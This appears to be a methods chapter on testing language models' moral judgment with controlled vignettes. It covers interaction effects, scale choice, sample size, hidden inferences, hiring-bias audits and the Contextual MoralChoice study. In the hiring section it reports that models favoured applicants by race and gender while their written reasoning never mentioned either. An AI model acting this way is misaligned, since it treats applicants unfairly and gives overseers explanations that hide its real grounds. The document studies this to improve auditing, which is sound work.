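Some interactions disappear when we describe the factors differently. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. The effect of happiness therefore reverses when the factors are "virtuous" and "happy", but if we replace "happy" with "gets what they deserve", the effect is positive for both kinds of person. Brown argues that only a naive form of additivity, which counts overlapping parts of a case twice, is fallacious. The corrected form is compatible with the Kantian view, but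 for that reason it does not let us assume that a difference between one pair of cases will also hold between another pair. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by writing down the verdict they expect for each complete version of a case, because these verdicts do not depend on how anyone divides the case into factors.

### Probabilities, log-odds and the ends of the scale

Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose the same fact raises the share of "wrong" answers from 0.50 to 0.73 in one case and from 0.90 to 0.96 in another. The *odds* of a "wrong" answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds.

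| Share judged wrong | Change in probability | Odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.73 | +0.23 | 1 → 2.7 | about +1.0 |
| 0.90 → 0.96 | +0.06 | 9 → 24 | about +1.0 |

The interaction is 0.17 when measured in probabilities but almost zero in log-odds, because the fact multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in both cases. A linear regression measures interactions in probabilities and a logistic regression measures them in log-odds, so two testers could analyse the same answers and disagree about whether the factors interact.

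Probabilities are the better scale for practical consequences, since 23 extra condemnations in every hundred answers matter more than six. To measure how strongly a fact pushes the model toward an answer, log-odds are better. A language model produces a one-word answer by giving every possible word a score, and at the usual settings the gap between two words' scores is the log-odds of one against the other. If a fact widened this gap by the same amount in every case, its effect would seem largest in probabilities when the verdict was close.

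The interaction in Maya's case doesn't depend on the scale. It also appears in log-odds, where Thursday adds about 0.13 to the film average and 0.72 to the emergency average. A reversal is even safer evidence of an interaction, because an effect that is positive in one case and negative in another keeps those signs on any scale that preserves the order of the answers.

An effect may have no room to appear near the end of a scale. A share of 0.98 can rise by only 0.02, and a case already rated 7 out of 7 for wrongness cannot be rated higher. Rachels's pair may have this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, one critic, Trammell, argued in 1975 that Smith and Jones are both so malicious that our intuitions may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference between killing and letting die.

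Switching to log-odds only partly solves this problem. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 equals a rise from 0.50 to 0.67 in log-odds, but it is far harder to detect. If the true share of "wrong" verdicts is 0.98, all 20 runs will return "wrong" about two thirds of the time, and the estimated log-odds will be infinite. It is better to pilot the vignettes and choose versions for which the share of "wrong" verdicts starts well away from 0 and 1.

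### Why interactions need larger samples

The average effect of the day is the mean of two estimates, one from the film cases and one from the emergency cases. The interaction is the difference between them. Averaging two independent, equally noisy estimates reduces the noise and subtracting them increases it, so the interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting an interaction of the same size as the average effect therefore takes four times as many vignettes, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

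In the experiment with 50 vignettes, the average effect of the day had a standard error of 0.028. The standard error of the interaction would be about 0.057, which gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.23 around the estimate of 0.12. Detecting an interaction of 0.04 with 80% probability would take nearly 800 vignettes. Fewer would be needed if the day's effects in the film and emergency versions of the same vignette tend to rise and fall together, because subtracting one effect from the other then removes the variation they share.

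*Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and Incorrect Inference in Randomized Experiments* warns that most experiments are too small to detect interactions and that the significant estimates they do produce are likely to be considerably exaggerated. With 50 vignettes, an estimated interaction would have to exceed about 0.11 to be significant. If the true value were 0.04, any significant positive estimate would be nearly three times that or more.

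The same paper suggests that researchers who care mainly about the separate effects can leave out the versions that combine the treatments, which makes better use of the sample. In Maya's case, that would mean dropping the version with an emergency on a Thursday. This is a poor choice for someone testing moral judgment, because the model's fault is easiest to see in that version.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of factors. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and a tester who searches all of them will probably find an apparent interaction by chance. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* recommends starting with one broader test of whether a factor matters at all. This is the right place to start for an irrelevant detail, which should not matter in any combination.

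### Measuring interactions without a baseline

The calculation for Maya treats the film and Tuesday as *baselines*, the levels against which the tester measures a change. If Y(a, b) is the mean verdict when the two factors have levels a and b, and a₀ and b₀ are the baselines, the conventional interaction is

Y(a, b) − Y(a₀, b) − Y(a, b₀) + Y(a₀, b₀)

This gives 0.12 for an emergency on a Thursday. The other three combinations automatically get zero because each includes a baseline level. If we make the emergency the baseline instead of the film, the emergency on a Thursday gets zero and the film on a Thursday gets −0.12. Both results describe the same pattern, which is easy to see with only two reasons. But when there are dozens of names or occupations, the arbitrary choice of baseline can change which combinations seem to interact most strongly.

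Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, propose a measure that avoids this problem, the *average marginal interaction effect*, or AMIE. It takes the effect of changing both factors together and subtracts the average effect of each:

AMIE = [Y(a, b) − Y(a₀, b₀)] − average effect of a₀ → a − average effect of b₀ → b

An easy way to calculate how much the weight of one fact depends on another is to compare each version's share with the share that the average effects alone would predict. In Maya's case, the overall mean is 0.54. The film adds 0.27 and the emergency subtracts 0.27, while Thursday adds 0.04 and Tuesday subtracts 0.04.

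| Version | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, Tuesday | 0.80 | 0.77 | +0.03 |
| Film, Thursday | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| Emergency, Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Emergency, Thursday | 0.34 | 0.31 | +0.03 |

The AMIE between two versions is the difference between their entries in the last column. For the two emergency versions it is 0.06, the day's effect in emergencies (0.14) minus its average effect (0.08). The choice of baseline version doesn't change the last column.

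The AMIE depends on the mix of cases. If nine out of ten cases were about films, the average effect of the day would be about 0.03, and the AMIE between the emergency versions would rise from 0.06 to about 0.11. The conventional interaction would still be 0.12. Egami and Imai say that the research question should decide which measure to use. The conventional measure suits a factor with a natural baseline, such as the absence of an emergency, while the AMIE suits factors like religion or occupation, which have none. Either measure can be used to test whether any interaction exists, because the AMIEs are all zero exactly when the conventional interactions are.

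Egami and Imai applied their method to an experiment in Uganda, in which 544 voters chose between fictional presidential candidates. The candidates' records had seven levels, such as a village politician with a good record or a businessman without one, and no obvious baseline. Carlson's original study had found that voters favoured candidates of their own ethnicity only when those candidates had good records. The new analysis also found a clear interaction between ethnicity and record, and another between record and campaign promises.

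### Deciding which interactions are faults

Before running the test, the tester should write down which interactions a good judge would show. The tester can do this even if, as Dancy holds, the weight of a reason depends on its context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who defend moral principles reply that this dependence may itself follow rules. Even someone who doubts that any finite set of rules covers all of morality can predict the verdicts on four versions of one case.

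Suppose a doctor gives a patient a blood transfusion. The patient either agreed to it or refused it, and was either competent to decide or delirious. On a common view in medical ethics, a refusal settles the matter only if the patient is competent, which makes competence an enabler in Dancy's sense. Here is how much a refusal raises the share of answers that call the doctor's act wrong, for two invented models:

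| | Competent patient | Delirious patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.85 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Model B | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

The averages are identical, but only Model A distinguishes a competent refusal from a delirious one. Model B may be reacting only to the word "refused". It lacks an interaction it should have, so a tester who looked only for unwanted interactions would miss the fault. The plan could require an effect of at least 0.50 for competent patients and less than 0.10 for delirious ones. Some people think that even a delirious patient's resistance carries some weight, because forced treatment is distressing. A tester who agrees should predict an effect for delirious patients that is smaller but not negligible.

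The plan should set the expected effect of an irrelevant detail at zero for every level of the other factors. Suppose a name adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a model will recommend a job applicant. A borderline applicant's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but a strong applicant's rises only from 0.95 to 0.97. In probabilities, the name seems to matter only when the case is close, although it shifts the log-odds equally in both cases. The effect is a fault on either scale, but an audit made up of clear cases could easily miss it, and an average over mostly clear cases would make it look trivial.

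The tester therefore needs plenty of close cases, and can find them by running the applications without names and keeping those with shares between 0.40 and 0.60. Some will have landed in that range by chance, so the tester should measure the unnamed versions again in the main experiment. The tester should also measure the noise floor separately for close and clear cases, since verdicts on close cases are generally less stable.

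The plan should include only a few interactions, each between two factors. Egami and Imai point out that a three-way interaction is hard to interpret in the conventional way, because it describes how one factor changes the way another changes the effect of a third. The plan should also say whether the test uses probabilities or log-odds, and the sample should be large enough to detect the smallest interaction that matters. If the tester finds an unexpected interaction, such as a name effect that appears only for women, they should retest it on new vignettes before reporting it as a fault.

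## Whether a vignette isolates one fact and stands for real cases

Replacing the film with the emergency probably changes more than Maya's reason, so the 0.54 drop in the share of "wrong" verdicts may not be the effect of her reason alone, as we have described it so far. Someone who goes to see a film could usually have phoned a friend first, while someone rushing a neighbour to hospital may not have had the chance. Neither version mentions a phone call, so readers may make different assumptions about it in each.

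*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) names the condition that fails here. Two versions of a vignette have *information equivalence* if every reader would form the same beliefs about the background from either one, where the background is everything that the changed fact would not itself affect. Assigning the versions at random does not ensure this, because the wording itself causes the difference in beliefs. Without information equivalence, the difference between the verdicts need not match the effect of the fact that the tester meant to change.

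In July 2015 Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a fictional country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers asked whether they would support an attack, and also what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and alliances. In the plain version of the story, the two groups gave different answers to every background question. Those told it was a democracy imagined a richer country that was more likely to be white, Christian and allied with the United States. Their reluctance to attack it could therefore have come partly from assuming it was an ally.

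The differences were all in the direction that real-world patterns would suggest. Dafoe and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers know roughly which features go together and update their beliefs accordingly. A tester can therefore predict many hidden changes by asking what usually accompanies the changed fact in real life.

### What a language model assumes about a price

Language models fill gaps in a similar way. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, ran into this problem while trying to predict what shoppers would buy, rather than testing a model's own judgment. They set the price of each of 40 grocery products at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price. They then had GPT-4o mini fill in some blanks, such as what the product had cost last time, what a rival brand cost and how many days remained before the product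 expired. An experimenter who changes today's price does not change any of these, but the model's answers for all three rose with the price.

The researchers also asked the model 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product, and put similar questions to 991 Americans. As the price rose, fewer people said they would buy. The model said yes more often at first and then less often, even excluding the price of zero, which is an odd case for any shopper. A plausible explanation is that the model answered as if the rival brand had also become expensive, which would give a shopper less reason to refuse a high price.

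Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product costs $8" can mean that an experimenter set the price at $8 or that a shopper happened to find it there. The price is evidence about the shop only in the second case. The two readings have different right answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same words.

They tried several remedies. Giving the simulated shoppers an age, income and other personal details improved the predictions but did not fully correct them. Stating a fixed price for the rival created a new distortion, apparently because mentioning that price made it too important. In the Coca-Cola test, the simulated shoppers now bought Coke if and only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers are often inattentive and do not follow this rule.

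Past a point, adding personal detail also made the predictions less accurate. With 14 demographic facts, the predicted share of buyers was wrong by 0.23 on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 0.10. But after the researchers added ten more facts, such as attitudes to risk and to the environment, the error rose to 0.20.

As a remedy, they favour revealing the design to the model. They told it that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that each customer saw only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting customers instead of as a customer, so disclosure may not account for all of the improvement. Disclosure also has a drawback in a test of moral judgment, because it reveals to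 the model that it is taking part in an experiment.

### The hidden change in Maya's case

We can work out what such a gap might do to the verdicts on Maya. Suppose the model assumes in 90% of the film runs that she could have warned her friend, but in only 20% of the emergency runs. Suppose also that failing to give a possible warning adds 0.30 to the share of "wrong" verdicts, whatever her reason:

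| | Story states she could not warn | Story states she could warn | Story leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Emergency | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Change from film to emergency | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.54 |

The reason itself lowers the share by only 0.33. The other 0.21 comes from what the model assumed about the warning (a 0.70 difference in that assumption, times 0.30).

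A tester who wants to know how much weight the model gives to an emergency as such needs the 0.33 figure. The 0.54 figure may better predict the verdicts people will get when they ask a chatbot for advice, because they also leave things out, and it is sensible to assume that an emergency left no time to phone. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, show how researchers can separate the effect of a detail itself from the effect of what respondents infer from it, by stating a background fact to some respondents and withholding it from others.

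People make inferences of this kind when they judge accidents. In the ten experiments of *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023), with 2,043 participants, a harmful outcome made people think that harm had been more likely. They then judged the agent more negligent and culpable. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2018) likewise concludes that, when different people judge each version, outcomes affect their judgments by changing how probable the harm seems. So a tester who changes only whether a careless act injures someone also changes how careless the act seems.

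Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* treats it as a cognitive distortion, while Nobes et al. (2023) also consider that people may be updating rationally. An accident is some evidence that the behaviour was dangerous, unless the story has already given the odds. To isolate the outcome, a tester should therefore state the risk in both versions.

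### Why mention the day at all?

Irrelevant details raise a related difficulty because readers may assume they matter. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists maxims from his work, which include giving neither too much nor too little information and being relevant. Listeners rely on speakers to follow these maxims, so if a friend tells you that Maya broke her promise on a Thursday, you may wonder why they mentioned the day. Perhaps the person moving house had taken a day off work, which would make the broken promise more harmful.

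The model's harsher verdicts on Thursdays could come from inferring that the day matters because the story mentions it. That inference is reasonable in a four-sentence story where every other detail matters, but much less so in a long medical record or a rambling email, where nobody chose each detail to make a point. A reaction to an irrelevant sentence in a short vignette is therefore weak evidence that the model would react to the same detail in a long document.

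Psychologists disagree about how much of people's sensitivity to irrelevant details comes from assuming that whatever they are told is relevant. Adding uninformative details to a description often weakens the influence of the informative ones, which is called the *dilution effect*. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless found that the effect disappeared when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007) and found weak support for this explanation, if any. *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) answers that critique, but *The dilution effect*, a later study with witness testimony, still found dilution after minimising conversational cues. Assumed relevance may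 therefore excuse a reaction to an irrelevant detail, but testers should not take for granted that it does.

### Closing the gaps

A tester can state the background facts in every version, for example that Maya's phone was dead, but this works only for the facts the tester thinks of. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength, readers' beliefs about those features and closely related ones became more alike across versions, though seldom identical. Beliefs about its region, religion and wealth still differed widely. Telling readers that the situation was general, not about a specific country, did not help.

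Stating a fact can even make the problem worse. If the story is set in the Middle East, the word "democracy" becomes a stronger clue about the country's religion than it would be with no location given. Long lists of facts also produce implausible cases and, as the Coca-Cola test showed, can give a minor fact too much weight.

Dafoe and colleagues isolated the changed fact better when chance decided it within the story. In their story, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or the president survives and the country stays a democracy. Because luck decides which happens, the outcome gives readers little reason to imagine a different region or religion. Readers' background beliefs differed least between versions under this design, and those who read the "democracy" version were still less willing to attack.

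Maya's story can be changed in a similar way. She sets out on time with a dead phone, and on the way she either finds her injured neighbour or passes a cinema and goes in. Both versions share the same past, and she cannot phone in either. But the result applies only to stories of this kind, and abandoning a friend on impulse may seem worse than simply choosing to see a film. Dafoe and colleagues similarly worried that readers might sympathise with a president who had survived a shooting. They tested a version in which the target was a dictator whose death brought democracy, and got a similar result.

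An irrelevant detail can stand out when it is the only one in a story, so the tester can add the same filler to every version. If every story also mentions the weather and the removal van, the day no longer seems like the one odd detail. Filler may also weaken the model's response to the facts that matter, so the tester should measure that response with the filler in place.

In any design, the tester should check what the model inferred. In a *manipulation check*, the tester asks about the fact that was supposed to change, such as whether Maya had a choice about missing the move. In a *placebo test*, the tester asks about something that should have stayed the same, such as how likely it is that she could have warned her friend. The best placebo questions concern facts that could affect the verdict and that the model might plausibly infer differently after the swap. Each question needs its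 own conversation, because asking about a warning just before asking for a verdict would draw the model's attention to it. The answers show what the model infers when asked, which may differ from what it relied on when judging.

Human reviewers who do not know the expected result can also read both versions and list everything that seems to differ between the two situations. They might notice that Maya "had to" go to the hospital but "went" to the cinema. They may miss associations peculiar to a model, so their review supplements the questions to the model but does not replace them.

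An added sentence makes the prompt longer, whatever its content, and the extra length could itself change the verdicts. The tester can compare it with a neutral sentence of the same length, perhaps about the colour of the van. If the sentence about Thursday raises the share of "wrong" verdicts by 0.08 and the one about the van raises it by 0.07, the day accounts for little of the increase. Several neutral sentences are better than one, in case the van's colour also affects the verdicts.

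### Picking out the facts that matter

The writer of a vignette without stray details has already done part of the judging. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out that published moral vignettes usually keep only the facts that matter, describe them in words like "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit dilemma. In real life, someone has to notice what matters before weighing it. The researchers ran two experiments to see how much help from the vignettes had inflated the models' apparent ability.

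The first study used 12 vignettes from published collections, including the case of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. Six models and members of the public listed up to five morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and named any missing information. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers, without scoring the verdicts against an answer key.

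The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant detail. In one, a cat rescue volunteer visits a possible foster home. The weather is warm, a train passes and dogs bark. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and the volunteer's boss says not to tell anyone. This time 586 people rated the answers, some of which were written by professional philosophers.

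The models' advantage at identifying relevant features disappeared, and for some it reversed. The numbers below are log-odds of beating the human answer, so zero means an even chance:

| Model | Published vignettes | New, cluttered vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no clear difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
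| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

These differences are modest. Raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer (+0.33) about 58% of the time and Claude's (−0.35) about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighting the features of the new stories. No model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, which suggests that the difficulty was in noticing what mattered.

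The irrelevant details are only one possible cause of the reversal. The second set of stories was also new to the models, used less loaded language and had different raters, mostly British instead of North American. The models may have lost the benefit of having read the published cases during training. A cleaner experiment would give the models the same new stories with and without the irrelevant details.

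Some of the added details are also open to the objection about conversational relevance. In one story, "a gay man" is deciding whether to turn off his grandmother's life support. A reader might reasonably wonder whether the story mentions his sexuality to hint at his relations with the family he has to consult. A model that listed this detail as relevant could be showing poor moral judgment or making a normal assumption about why a storyteller would include it.

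The comparison with people also has limits. For each story, the researchers picked the best of several human answers but used the first answer from each model, so they were not comparing the models with a typical person. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have preferred a certain style of writing. The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's, which could mean that the public reasons equally well about such cases or that the raters could not recognise expertise. However many people rate the answers, 12 stories, nearly all about personal relationships, are a small sample of moral problems.

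Newer models had already replaced all six models in the study when Kilov, Hendy and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The reversal is a good reason to test current models on cluttered cases, but it doesn't show how well they would do.

### Comparing a survey with real votes

Even a perfectly controlled vignette may not predict how its subjects behave outside the experiment. The best evidence on this comes from studies of people. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, education and country of origin, then voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) saw that these votes were almost a vignette experiment with real consequences.

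In the votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. In 2014 the researchers showed fictional applicants to 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same towns, using five survey designs. The most accurate design showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked for a decision on each. Its estimates differed from the real effects by an average of 2 percentage points across all the applicants' attributes, and it reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly.

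The design most like the leaflets, in which respondents read a short paragraph about one applicant at a time, did surprisingly badly. It showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. About 72% of these respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% of those who saw pairs in a table. The researchers suspect that many people reading single paragraphs were not paying much attention. A separate sample of students and university staff also did not reproduce the penalty, even when they saw applicants in a paired table.

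The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants would fail. The best design implied a rejection rate of 21%, but the real rate was 37%. Hainmueller and colleagues conclude that a good survey can recover the relative importance of different facts without getting the overall level right.

None of this shows that vignettes predict what a language model will do. A model does not get bored in the way a survey respondent does, and showing it two applicants together may reveal the purpose of the test. The method of comparing vignette results with decisions in the setting that matters does carry over, and a realistic-looking prompt does not replace that comparison.

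### Adding the company to a hiring prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made part of this comparison for hiring. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed racial and gender bias from simple résumé tests. Karvonen and Marks repeated such a test with real résumés from information technology, changing the names to signal race and gender. The instructions worked again, and the racial gaps in interview rates were below 2 percentage points for the four open models.

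They then added information that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta in the prompt, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

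The name's effect depended on the rest of the prompt in ways that were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that condition, the researchers had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. A model that rejects almost everyone can show little bias in its decisions, so some of the differences between prompts may reflect how many decisions were close.

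Adding a company description also changes several things at once. Meta's included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour some groups. Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size. They also looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. In the 63 résumés they examined where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either. Reading a model's explanation therefore can't replace changing these attributes and comparing the decisions.

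Later work supports the general warning, but not every detail. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models were biased toward women when the prompts, companies and résumé formats were Japanese, and explicit fairness instructions did not remove the bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés containing subtle social cues. Asking for a rationale reduced bias in some models and increased it in others, so the improvement Karvonen and Marks saw when models reasoned first may not generalise.

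Even their longer prompts did not closely match real hiring. They usually lacked a detailed job description, and no recruiter read the model's recommendation before deciding. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures models' preferences on workplace questions, likewise cautions that its results describe how a model responds to a proposition, not how it behaves as part of a hiring process. An employer who wants to know how a model behaves in its hiring process has to run the swaps through the whole process, with its own prompts, job descriptions and typical applicants.

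## Experiments that change facts that ought to matter

Researchers were already asking whether language models respond to context before ChatGPT existed. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. BERT turns each phrase into a long list of numbers. They took the lists for questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction in which the lists varied most. Good and bad actions fell toward opposite ends, so a phrase's position along that direction gave it a moral score between −1 and 1.

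They also asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no moral questions. Some questions named only an action, such as "kill", and others added context, such as "kill time". The students' answers changed with the context, and BERT's scores also extended to phrases with context. But both BERT and the students rated having a gun negatively across different contexts.

This was a weak test of moral responsiveness because "kill time" changes the meaning of "kill", so a model can pass by knowing the idiom. The evidence that context affected the students is also flawed, because Schramowski and colleagues tested whether the average absolute change was above zero, which ordinary inconsistency in the students' answers could also cause.

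*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder question of when a fact justifies breaking a rule. Jumping a queue is usually wrong, but perhaps not for someone who only wants to ask where the toilet is. According to Sauter and Schirmer, models failed to apply rules flexibly in new contexts, although step-by-step reasoning could substantially change their answers.

Models can now read a whole case and choose an action, so a tester can change one fact and measure how often the choice changes. Sauter and Schirmer did this with 22 models in November 2025, using their dataset Contextual MoralChoice.

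### Three kinds of reason to break a rule

They began with 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas and kept those in which three annotators had agreed that exactly one of the two possible actions broke a moral rule. GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. This left 302 dilemmas, of which 108 had all three variations. Here is how they changed a case about hostages:

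| Version | Number of dilemmas | The hostage case |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 302 | Killing a gang's leader is the only way to save its hostages |
| Consequentialist | 269 | The killing could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotional | 138 | A recording carries terrified screams and pleas for help |
| Relational | 178 | The hostages are "your family" |

Each model answered every version 60 times. For each dilemma, the shift is

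shift = P(break the rule, changed version) − P(break the rule, base version)

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 30% of its answers to the base version and 42% of its answers to the family version, the shift is +0.12. Sauter and Schirmer average these shifts over the dilemmas and treat the result as an average marginal component effect (AMCE). But they never combined two variations, so the average can't show interactions, such as whether a family tie matters less when many lives are at stake.

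In the base versions, 19 of the 22 models leaned toward keeping the rule. The variations made nearly all of them more willing to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. These are the averages for each developer's models on the 108 dilemmas with all three variations:

| Models | Base share breaking the rule | Consequentialist shift | Emotional shift | Relational shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
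| OpenAI | 0.29 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.36 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Mistral | 0.43 | +0.13 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Meta | 0.47 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

Most models reacted most strongly to consequences, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more to suffering and relationships. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to shift less than their predecessors, while newer open models tended to shift more. GPT-5.1, for instance, shifted by only 0.04 to 0.05 on the full dataset. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they repeated the experiment with it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. Five of the six average shifts changed by at most about 0.015, but Qwen's response to consequences fell from 0.175 to 0.116.

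Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's sensitivity does not depend on how strictly it follows rules to begin with. For each variation, they fitted a straight line predicting a model's new share from its base share. A slope of 1 would mean strict and lenient models shift equally. The slopes were 1.07, 0.87 and 0.89, and all three confidence intervals included 1.

With only 22 models, though, those intervals are wide. The fitted line for the emotional variation predicts a shift of about 0.08 for a model that starts at 0.30, and about 0.055 for one that starts at 0.50. The experiment found no clear sign that sensitivity depends on the baseline, but it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

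### How people's judgments shifted

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, which concerned killing, taking away freedom, breaking the law and neglecting a duty. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma. The last column below gives the average shift of the 22 models on all dilemmas about the same four rules, with each rule counted equally:

| Variation | People | 95% interval for people | Models |
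|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.13 | +0.10 |
| Emotional | +0.11 | 0.04 to 0.18 | +0.07 |
| Relational | +0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | +0.06 |

People reacted most to relationships, while models reacted most to consequences. However, the intervals for people overlap so much that a second survey could well rank the variations differently. The instructions also told people to follow their gut feeling, which may have strengthened their reactions to suffering and family. Most respondents were under 35 and from European backgrounds.

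A model that agreed with people about the base cases did not necessarily shift its judgments as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, on 13 of the 20 base cases. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only seven, yet its shifts followed people's more closely in two of the three variations. In the emotional variation, its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with people's. GPT-5.1 agreed on nine cases, but its shifts had almost no correlation with people's.

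This can happen because a verdict and a change in verdict are different quantities. Suppose 50% of people would smuggle medicine for a stranger and 80% would do it for their own child. A model that chooses to smuggle 50% of the time in both cases matches people on the stranger but misses the effect of the family tie. If another model chooses to smuggle 10% of the time for a stranger and 40% for a child, it differs from people in both cases, but the family tie raises its rate by the same 30 percentage points.

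The survey is too small to show which models respond most like people. If the versions were divided evenly among participants, about 33 people judged each one. Chance alone would then typically move the measured shift for a single dilemma by about 0.12, as much as the largest average shift. This noise lowers the correlations even for a model that responds exactly as people do. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only six of the 66 did.

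### Did the models weigh the new facts?

All three variations favour breaking the rule, so a model that became more willing to break rules whenever a dilemma grew more elaborate would also show positive shifts. Sauter and Schirmer did not include a version with a new reason to *keep* the rule, such as the gang taking revenge on other captives. They also acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes. Matched cues in both directions, like those of Blandfort and colleagues, could show whether the models were responding to the reasons or just becoming more willing to break rules.

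The appendices answer part of this objection. Base dilemmas averaged 36 words, consequentialist versions 46, emotional versions 49 and relational versions only 38, so extra length is unlikely to explain the effect of family ties. Added text also did not always produce a shift. In 27 dilemmas about cheating, mentioning good consequences raised rule-breaking by just 0.004 on average, compared with 0.139 in dilemmas about disabling someone. When a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations changed people's judgments a lot but barely affected the models'.

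Greater uncertainty is another possible explanation. Anything that makes a model less sure of its answers pulls its share of rule-breaking toward 0.5, and most models started below that. The researchers also recorded 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer to one form of the question, although for most models fewer than 5% of answers were refused or invalid. Uncertainty should not move a model that starts at 0.5, but the fitted lines predict that such a model would still shift by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, so uncertainty is probably not the main cause.

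Other results fit a general tilt better. In a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user, some models completely reversed their choice when the text spelled out the harm a ban would prevent. Adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" to the same dilemma also produced complete reversals. People shifted only moderately when the text mentioned the consequences.

Sauter and Schirmer also produced shifts in Llama-3.1-8B without changing the text. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the base and changed versions, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made the model more likely to break the rule. Adding this average to the model's activity while it processed base dilemmas raised the probability of rule-breaking by roughly 0.10 to 0.13 at the strongest setting.

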